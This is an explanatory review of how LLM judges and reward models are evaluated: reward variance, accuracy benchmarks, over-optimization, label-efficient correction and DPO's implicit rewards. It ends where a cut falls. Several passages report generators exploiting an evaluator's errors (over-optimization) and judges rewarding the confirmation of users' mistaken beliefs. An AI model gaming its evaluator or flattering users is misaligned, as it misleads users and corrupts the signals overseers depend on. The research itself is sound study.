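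Personalization also makes the critics' complaint about agreement more pressing. If a user likes having their mistaken beliefs confirmed, a judge that predicts this user's choices perfectly will reward a generator for confirming them. A developer can avoid this by personalizing only the choice between correct responses, but then the judge needs a separate way to recognize correctness.

### Making one decision from many opinions

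The main practical objection is that a distribution of opinions must eventually become a single decision. A leaderboard has to rank its entries, a content filter has to show or hide each comment, and reinforcement learning requires one number for each response. Predicting the whole distribution may therefore seem pointless.

One reply is that majority labels also come from a rule for combining opinions, and not always a good one. Suppose everyone gives response A a 4 out of 5, while 60% of people give response B a 5 and 40% give it a 2. The most common rating favors B. The average favors A, by 4 to 3.8, and so does a rule that protects the least satisfied people. To choose among these rules, a developer needs the distribution of ratings, not just the most common one. The distribution also matters for safety filters, since it may make sense to hide a comment that 30% of people consider a threat.

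Keeping a judge's own probabilities can also improve its individual decisions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better than taking its most probable score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 45% chance of a 4, a 40% chance of a 5 and a 15% chance of a 3. The average is 4.25. If it gives another response a 45% chance of a 4, a 15% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 3, the average is 3.75. The most probable score is 4 both times, so using it would discard the judge's preference for the first response. Averaging doesn't require the judge's probabilities to match the spread of human opinion, so this finding supports keeping distributions more than fitting them to people.

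Social-choice theory, which studies rules for combining preferences, gives the objection a sharper form. In the cycle above, whichever response the developer picks, two-thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. With at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

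- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

This result applies to anyone who combines rankings, including those who train on majority labels, so it doesn't count against predicting the distribution. The result also has limits. Cycles can't occur if the options can be ordered on a single scale, such as length, and everyone prefers responses closer to their own ideal length. Ratings contain more information than rankings, and averaging them avoids the theorem, but only if one person's 4 means the same as another's. A chatbot often doesn't need a group ranking, because it can give different users different responses.

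A trained generator may also fail to reproduce the 60–40 split, even if the reward model represents it perfectly. A Bradley–Terry model expresses this split as a score gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap / weight of the drift penalty). If the generator starts out equally likely to produce A or B, a penalty weight of 1 leads it to produce A 60% of the time. A weight of 0.1 lets it move further toward high scores, so it produces A about 98% of the time and the minority's preference almost disappears from the output.

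### Estimating a distribution from a few labels

Predicting distributions also requires more than one annotation per item, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets contain only one. With five annotators and a true split of 60 to 40, the observed share for A will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, so a judge that predicts the spread correctly may appear wrong because of sampling error.

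But majority labels have the same problem. In this example, the five annotators have a 32% chance of producing a majority for B. Lyu and colleagues recount that the ChaosNLI project collected 100 new annotations for each of a selected set of SNLI and MNLI items, and the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Typical items may be less contested than these. But on contested items, a small sample can produce a majority label that looks certain and is wrong, whereas a 3–2 split at least shows some doubt.

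A judge can also learn an item's distribution of ratings from similar items. Given thousands of similar comments with one rating each, a model can learn, for example, that about 60% of people accept comments of this kind, just as a Bradley–Terry model learns probabilities from single votes. This works only if the model picks up the similarities that matter to people, and checking whether it has worked still requires some items with many annotators.

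Better questions can partly make up for having few ratings per item. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, using one rating to decide whether to allow or suppress an item gave a different decision from the whole population's for 30% of items. Of the changes the researchers tried, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped developers most in picking a good judge. But one rating per item worked as well as three if the single rater's options covered every answer a rater might want to give and the three raters' options didn't. A developer who can't afford more annotators could therefore start by adding a "maybe" option.

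## The case for judging an evaluator by its results

Human votes, answer keys and label distributions all provide a standard for an evaluator's verdicts. But developers usually want those verdicts in order to build a better generator or rank systems correctly, so some researchers judge an evaluator by the generator or ranking it helps produce.

Agreement with human annotators on a fixed test set is only a proxy for an evaluator's results in training. The test set usually contains older responses from other models, whereas in training the evaluator scores responses from the current generator, which keeps changing in response to the scores. Agreement also counts every mistake equally, even though the generator may never produce some of the misjudged responses and may learn to produce others every time.

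### Why a perfect ranking can make training slow

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. The further a response's score is above or below the average for the generator's responses, the more strongly training raises or lowers its probability. If all the scores are nearly the same, the generator hardly changes.

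*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with *reward variance*. For a given prompt, this is the average squared difference between a response's score and the generator's average score. The average weights each response by how likely the generator is to write it, so reward variance depends on the generator as well as the reward model.

Suppose a generator can give three answers to a question and starts out equally likely to give each one:

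| | Poor answer | Middling answer | Best answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score from reward model 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Score from reward model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

Reward model 1 ranks the answers perfectly. Reward model 2 puts the middling answer above the best one, so it gets only two of the three pairs right. In the simplest kind of generator, where each answer has its own adjustable number, one small training step raises the average quality in proportion to

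sum over answers of p² × (score − average score) × (quality − average quality)

where p is the probability of the answer, here 1/3. For reward model 1, the sum is (0.005 + 0 + 0.005) / 9, or about 0.001. For reward model 2, it is (0.317 + 0 + 0.133) / 9, or 0.05. The less accurate reward model therefore improves the generator 45 times faster at first, because it gives the poor answer a much lower score than the other two.

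Reward model 2's advantage doesn't last. With small steps and no penalty for drift, it raises the average quality from 0.5 to about 0.64, but then the generator shifts from the best answer to the middling one and the average falls back to 0.5. Reward model 1 would eventually lead the generator to give the best answer every time. Which reward model is better therefore depends on how long training lasts, and Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly stop after a few passes through the prompts.

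Scale explains much of this example. If we stretch reward model 1's scores to 0, 0.5 and 1, its ranking stays the same, but its first step becomes slightly more effective than reward model 2's. Multiplying every score by 50 multiplies the reward variance by 2,500. To keep such differences from deciding the result, Razin and colleagues put all reward models in their experiments on the same scale.

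A common scale doesn't always solve the problem, because a reward model can use most of its range on responses that the generator rarely writes. Suppose reward model 1 also gives gibberish a score of 0. Its scores would look well spread out on a test set with plenty of gibberish, but they would still barely separate the three answers that matter. Some training algorithms rescale the scores separately for each prompt, using only the generator's responses. This removes the difference in scale but also magnifies trivial differences on prompts where all the responses are about equally good.

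Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the generator. For example, a reward model that gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else works well for a generator that sometimes produces that answer, but is almost useless for one that practically never does.

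None of this applies to *best-of-N sampling*, in which the generator writes N responses and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. They used the scores of one reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" quality in place of human judgments. One of the reward models they tested was ArmoRM itself, and another was a version of ArmoRM that ranked responses the same way but gave them scores closer together. The rest learned from ArmoRM's preferences on pairs of responses written by Pythia, pairs written by other models, or a mixture.

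| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the learned models' advantage disappeared, as in the three-answer example.

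After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The researchers tested only a handful of reward models and had deliberately built one to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the generator, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

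### How well accuracy predicts the trained generator

Two studies from 2024 had already found that accuracy was an unreliable guide. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured *policy regret* ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the generator). This is the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. In practice, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the imperfect reward model achieved:

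share of gain = (quality after training on the imperfect model − starting quality) / (quality after training on the true reward − starting quality)

If quality starts at 2, and training on the true reward raises it to 6 while training on the imperfect model raises it to 5, the share is 0.75.

Nobody can write down the true reward for human preferences, so Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same base, reversing a different fraction of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain in best-of-N sampling and 0.64 in reinforcement learning. More accurate reward models were better on average, but models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Accuracy may predict results even less well in practice, because real reward models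 differ in more than the number of random mistakes in their training labels.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good responses with average ones, probably because training moves the generator toward very good responses. For best-of-N sampling, comparing average responses with poor ones was more useful. Wen and colleagues also found that a test with more responses per prompt predicted results better for the same annotation budget.

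Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different points in the reward models' training. Moderately accurate reward models produced better generators than the most accurate ones. The evidence for a paradox is weak, though. Three other reward models scored the generators, and these scorers were right only 70% to 78% of the time on their own tests, about the same as the most accurate reward models in the experiment. A generator could therefore have scored highest by exploiting the scorers' mistakes.

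In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy with results on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They also tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, with 16 responses to each prompt from math, coding, factual and other tests. The models' average results across these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. A good accuracy benchmark is therefore a useful guide when choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling.

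The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same generator, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3 SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse generators, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good ones, with averages near 60. This range excludes reward models that didn't match the generator. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the generator had different starting points, even for reward models at the top of the benchmark. Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used to train the generator.

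The mismatched starting points weren't very different. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, from which some of the mismatched reward models came, are both versions of the same Llama base model with different later training. The experiment doesn't show why the starting point matters so much. Perhaps a reward model that starts from the generator is better at separating the responses that generator tends to write, which would fit the theory of reward variance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own generator instead of downloading the finished model.

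Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia and Llama generators with four public reward models, and the best reward model varied by generator. Training with the reward model that had the highest reward variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise accordingly.

### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

A generative reward model writes an explanation before its verdict, so developers can check its reasoning as well as its choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. An accuracy test counts a reward model as correct even if it picks the first response because of its bullet points. But a generator trained on many such verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic.

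Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter generator. The reward kept rising in both cases, but the generator trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The two reward models differed much more in their explanations. For each pair, Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation of why the preferred response was better, except on HelpSteer3, where it combined the human annotators' explanations. It then checked whether the reward model's explanation contained the same main reason. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

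Lai and colleagues then compared how well label accuracy and a *fidelity score* predicted the trained generators' average test result. The fidelity score is the share of verdicts that are correct and also pass the check on the explanation.

| Benchmark | Correlation with label accuracy | Correlation with fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

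These correlations come from a very small set of reward models, and the collapse with RRM-32B strongly affects them. Lai and colleagues list full results for six other trained generators, where the correlations are about 0.65 to 0.8 for label accuracy and 0.8 to 0.9 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still does better, but by much less. Two of these six reward models were also trained with a reward for passing a similar check.

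That training seemed to help. A 14-billion-parameter reward model raised the generator's average from 53.9 to 59.4 when trained only on correct verdicts, and to 61.7 when trained on verdicts and explanations.

An explanation that matches the reference may still only justify a choice that the reward model made on other grounds. The check could also penalize a valid reason that the reference left out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is minor, because the strongest judges rarely failed the check.

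### Over-optimization

A generator trained against an imperfect evaluator can get better and then get worse while its scores keep rising. This is called *over-optimization*. The evaluator scores some responses too high, and the harder the training algorithm searches for high scores, the more of these responses it finds. In the three-answer example, over-optimization begins once the poor answer is rare and the wrongly ranked pair starts to dominate.

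Random scoring errors alone don't necessarily make the generator worse. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, about half of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set therefore still improves quality, but by less than the score increases. Quality falls when the largest errors occur among the highest-scoring responses, for instance because the generator produces a style absent from the evaluator's training data.

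In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this develops. Measuring it accurately would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they let a "gold" reward model play the part of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimized against those, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

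gain = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original one, a measure of how far training has moved the generator. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It is back to zero when d reaches 7.4, and beyond that the generator is worse than before training.

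Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods fit the generator directly to preference pairs, so that its probabilities act as an implicit evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

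These studies left open how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. In their model, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer is wasting information in the comparisons. If K is much larger, further optimization brings no reliable gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In best-of-N sampling, K is approximately log N − 1 for large N, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

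The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. For each amount of data, they measured the peak gold score in best-of-N sampling, with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

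For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger models. Both formulas fit far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The pattern also held for the two smaller models when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a generator. Human annotators share biases that more of their data would not remove, so the returns could level off sooner with human labels.

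### Correcting a judge's estimates with a few human labels

When developers want a measurement, such as how often a chatbot fails, they can use a biased judge without repairing it. They need a small set of responses that both people and the judge have labeled, and a much larger set that only the judge has labeled. The small set shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, and they can correct the overall result for them.

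The traditional correction uses two error rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. Then

failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge flags 26% of a chatbot's responses, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the estimated failure rate is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%, which is less than half the judge's raw figure.

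The weakness of this method is that the error rates are estimates. If the false-positive rate were 18%, the result would be 13%, and at 22% it would be 7%. With 200 human-labeled responses, an error of two percentage points in this rate would be normal.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's result on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the small set, so it doesn't require estimating the error rates. Suppose the judge flags 26% of the large set, and on the small set it flags 28% while people find failures in 11%. The estimate is then 26 + (11 − 28), or 9%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but it will be imprecise if the judge's labels correlate only weakly with the human ones.

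*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both error rates together, using all the labels. It restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which prevents absurd estimates when there are few labels. The restriction can introduce a small bias, but it makes the estimate more stable. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that use one pair of error rates for all responses. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence had up to about 30% less error than the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

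All these methods assume that the human-labeled responses are a random sample of the responses under evaluation. Correcting a ranking therefore takes more human labels than correcting a single measurement. A judge may be more lenient toward responses that resemble its own, so its error rates for one chatbot don't necessarily apply to another. A developer who compares ten chatbots may need human labels for all ten.

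The number of human labels a judge can save is also limited. With unlimited judge labels, the best prediction-powered correction needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the human labels needed without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can save more than half of the human labels.

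For example, take a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge that gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The judge flags all the wrong answers, but also flags an equal number of correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 560. If the judge wrongly flagged only 2% of all answers, about 190 labels would be enough.

A developer testing a new model that may be better than any available judge is usually in the first situation. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical limit. A judge that halves the cost of annotation can still be well worth using, but it can't replace most of the annotators for the models that developers most want to measure.

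### Who scores the results?

Judging an evaluator by its results requires a way to score those results, which again raises the question of agreement with human annotators. To say that one reward model produced a better generator than another, a developer must compare the generators' responses. If people make the comparison, the better reward model is the one that led to responses people prefer. If an AI judge makes it, the developer needs to know whether to trust that judge.

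Most of the experiments on training used another reward model, rather than people, as the standard. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, Wen and colleagues used one of their own ten models, and the 2022 and 2026 studies of over-optimization used a large reward model. This makes the experiments affordable and gives them an exact definition of "true" quality. But the experiments measure how closely one evaluator's effects match another's scores, and people may judge the same responses differently.

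Lai and colleagues' results show how much the scoring can matter. Training with their best reward model raised the generator's average score on eight tests by 7.8 points. All of the net gain came from three tests of general conversation and instruction-following, which AI judges score. On each of the other five, which have answer keys or automatic checks, the generator did slightly worse than before training. The training may have improved the generator in ways that only show up in conversation, or it may have led the generator to write responses that AI judges score highly. Human comparisons of the responses could distinguish these explanations.

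Tests with answer keys avoid the problem, and Malik and colleagues mostly used such tests for best-of-N sampling. But when an automatic check exists, developers can often train the generator on it directly, without a reward model. They need evaluators most for open-ended requests, where the results are hardest to score.

Even if agreement remains the standard, looking at results changes what developers should measure. An evaluator can agree with people on older responses but disagree with them on responses from a generator trained to maximize its scores. To detect this, developers have to collect new human labels on the trained generator's responses, preferably at several points during training, to see when the evaluator's scores start to diverge from people's preferences.

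Judging an evaluator by its results takes a lot of compute, because each evaluator requires its own training run. And as Wen and colleagues point out, a bad generator doesn't show whether the evaluator or the training algorithm was at fault. Testing how often evaluators agree with people takes less compute and can rule out poor ones before training. If a generator then turns out badly, comparing the evaluator's judgments of its responses with people's can help find the cause. If both prefer the same responses, the developer should look at the training algorithm or the size of the gaps between the evaluator's scores.

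## Whether aligning a judge differs from aligning a generator

Developers usually build the judge and the generator as separate models, even when both start from the same base model. If learning to write what people want also taught a model to judge it, developers could align one model and use it for both jobs. But if a chatbot can write excellent responses and still judge poorly, they have to align and test the judge separately.

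### What each job requires

A generator has to write one good response to each prompt, while an evaluator has to rank any two responses correctly, including two bad ones and responses that no generator writes yet.

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, which make 45 pairs. A generator that gives the best response 99% of the time is almost perfect, however it divides the remaining 1%. If we ranked the responses by its probabilities, the nine pairs that include the best response would be in the right order, but the other 36 could be in random order, which would make the overall accuracy about 60%. Conversely, an evaluator whose only error is to swap the two best responses gets 44 of the 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 98%, but a generator trained to maximize its scores will give the second-best response every time.

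| | Generator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Make good responses probable | Put any two responses in the right order |
| Useful data | Good examples, or scores for its own responses | Comparisons that include bad responses |
| Mistakes that matter | Those in responses it often writes | Those on any responses it has to compare |
| How mistakes show up | In the text that users read | Only when someone checks the verdicts or trains a generator on them |

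The difference in data affects how well a model learns to rank responses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained several language models on only the preferred response from each preference pair. The models barely improved at ranking preferred responses above rejected ones, which isn't surprising, since the training data contained no examples of worse responses.

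### The argument that they are one problem

The case for treating the two jobs as one rests on the relation between rewards and probabilities that Christian and colleagues used to compare base models. For a response with reward r, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty ideally gives

new probability = old probability × e^(r / β) / Z

Here β is the weight of the drift penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

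r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The other term depends only on the generator and its starting model. Every generator therefore defines an *implicit reward model*, which gives a high score to responses that training has made more probable.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this into a training method in 2023. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the generator directly, without a separate reward model:

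loss = −log sigmoid(β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response))

where a response's log-ratio is log(new probability / old probability). For example, say training has made the chosen response 20 times as probable as before and the rejected one a fifth as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is log(20 / 0.2), or 4.6. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward model predicts that annotators will pick the chosen response 61% of the time.

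On this view, fitting an evaluator to people's choices is the same calculation as fitting a generator to them. The algebra is correct, but it describes a perfectly fitted generator and doesn't guarantee that an imperfect one will rank new responses well.

### Why DPO rarely changes a generator's ranking

Chen and colleagues measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the generator gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They compared four chat models with the ideal that perfect training on the annotators' preferences would reach from the same starting model. The ideal depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of values:

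| | Total probability: actual | Total probability: ideal | Adjusted for length: actual | Adjusted for length: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. The results based on total probability are below 50% partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, and every extra token makes a response less probable. Adjusting for length removes this effect but leaves the models close to chance. The ideal figures are somewhat high because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as an almost certain preference.

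An example shows why training has so little effect on the order. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model favors the worse of two answers by 20 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which makes it about 485 million times as probable. Length alone can produce a gap this large, because log-probabilities add up over a response. The better answer only has to be ten tokens longer, with each extra token lowering its log-probability by 2 nats.

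The DPO loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, because the new and old probabilities are still the same. It falls as soon as the gap begins to close, but the order flips only once all 20 nats are gone. At that point the loss is −log sigmoid(0.1 × 20), or 0.13. The larger the initial gap, the further the loss has to fall:

| Starting model's preference for the worse answer | Loss at which the order flips |
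|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.64 |
| 5 nats | 0.47 |
| 20 nats | 0.13 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 |

Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with DPO. By the time its loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order. The loss had fallen mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

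Even perfect training wouldn't correct every misranked pair. It multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by (s / (1 − s))^(1/β), where s is the share of people who prefer the better answer. If 80% prefer it and β is 0.1, the factor is 4^10, or about a million, which is less than the 485 million needed to reverse the ranking. In this example, at least 88% of people would have to prefer the better answer. The drift penalty is meant to preserve much of the starting model's ranking, because moving too far from that model can damage the generator's writing.

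There is some evidence of such damage. During DPO training, a model's ranking accuracy at first rose along with its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 rated its responses above a baseline's. As the model moved further from its starting point, its ranking accuracy kept rising but its win rate fell.

The implicit reward model can still be a good judge when ranking accuracy is low, because its scores depend on how much training has changed the probabilities. If training shrinks the gap in the example from 20 nats to 15, the generator still gives the worse answer a higher probability, but the implicit reward is higher for the better answer by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

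### Implicit reward models depend on wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these implicit scores with those of ordinary reward models, which they call explicit. Both kinds started from the same language models, learned from the same pairs with the same loss, and differed only in how they calculated the score. An explicit reward model uses the hidden state at the end of the response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

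The table gives their average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs from general chat. The averages cover six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models' weakness on chat comes from the way they learn. Suppose the training data prefer "Yes" to "No", and a test compares "Agreed" with "Disagreed". For simplicity, we can assume that every response is one token long and that the hidden states don't change. A language model calculates a number for each token and converts these numbers to probabilities. Training the implicit model raises the number for "Yes" and lowers the one for "No", but the gap between "Agreed" and "Disagreed" stays the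 same, so the model learns nothing about the second pair.

The explicit model learns which direction in the space of hidden states is associated with preferred responses. If "Agreed" produces a hidden state similar to that of "Yes", training that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Agreed", even though "Agreed" never appeared in the training data.

With longer responses, the implicit model can learn the opposite of the intended preference. Different phrasings of the same idea compete for probability, so making one more probable can make the others less probable and lower their implicit reward. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked every pair of the original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly,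 but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

That experiment was designed to expose the problem, and the effect on ordinary chat was much smaller. The implicit models also did better on math and code after training on chat, which the theory doesn't explain. Wording still mattered within math, where explicit models trained on one collection of problems scored 98.8% on another and implicit models scored 51.5%.

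An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. An implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid route when asked to write one. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn both skills.

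This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises a correct route's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its reward goes up considerably, but the generator will still almost never write it. A model can therefore be excellent at judging routes but useless for generating them, even when both tasks use the same probabilities.

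### Models that write well usually judge well

The puzzle shows that a model can have one ability without the other, but existing chatbots that write better responses mostly judge better too. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 language models as writers and as judges, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. It ranked them as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to those of an older GPT-4 model, and as judges by how closely their verdicts on such pairs matched GPT-4o's, measured by Cohen's kappa.

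The correlation between the two rankings, which Liu and colleagues call *generation-evaluation consistency*, was high on three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Spearman correlation, all pairs | Spearman correlation, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.793 | 0.971 |
| WildBench | – | 0.938 |

The filter removed pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, which were 58.3% of pairs on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. The highest correlations therefore come from judging relatively clear cases. They also depend on a strong oracle. The correlation on Arena-Hard was about 0.9 with Llama-3-70B as the oracle and far lower with much smaller models.

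Using a model as the oracle can also make generating and judging look more closely connected than they are. A model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will tend both to write responses that GPT-4o rates highly and to judge as GPT-4o does, whether or not people share those preferences. Liu and colleagues found a sign of this when they turned the judging task into a benchmark. The version with GPT-4o's labels ranked an earlier release of GPT-4o second among 23 models, while the version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

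They also measured how well the 23 models predicted human choices in HelpSteer3, using only pairs on which the annotators had a strong preference. These scores had a correlation of 0.813 with the models' human ranking on Chatbot Arena, but the prompts and the people were different. There were also clear exceptions. Qwen-2-72B scored 67.9 as a judge and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 58.0, although Haiku ranked 38th on Arena and Qwen 73rd.

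General ability may explain much of the correlation. The 23 models range from 2 billion to 405 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores on IFEval, a test that uses a program to check whether responses follow precise instructions, correlated with the Arena ranking more strongly (0.919) than judging scores did. In a rough calculation from the models' listed scores, holding IFEval scores constant reduces the correlation between judging HelpSteer3 and the Arena ranking to below 0.3, which could be chance with only 23 models. This adjustment may remove too much, since following instructions is part of writing a good response. Still, the high correlations don't show that aligning a given model as a generator will align it as a judge.

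### Following two models through training

To see whether the abilities to judge and to generate change together, researchers have to follow the same model through its training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, did this for two open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The models' developers had published copies of the base model, the model after training on example responses, and the model after DPO. For OLMo-2, they had also published a copy after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

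Training on human preferences tends to make a model's writing more predictable. The worry behind the study was that it might also make the model favor predictable writing when used as a judge, which would reward the problem and hide it. Reward models already inherit values from their base models, so a preference shared by generator and judge would not be surprising.

Each version of each model wrote very short stories for ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability by calculating how surprising each story's average token was under the other family's base model. Training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less.

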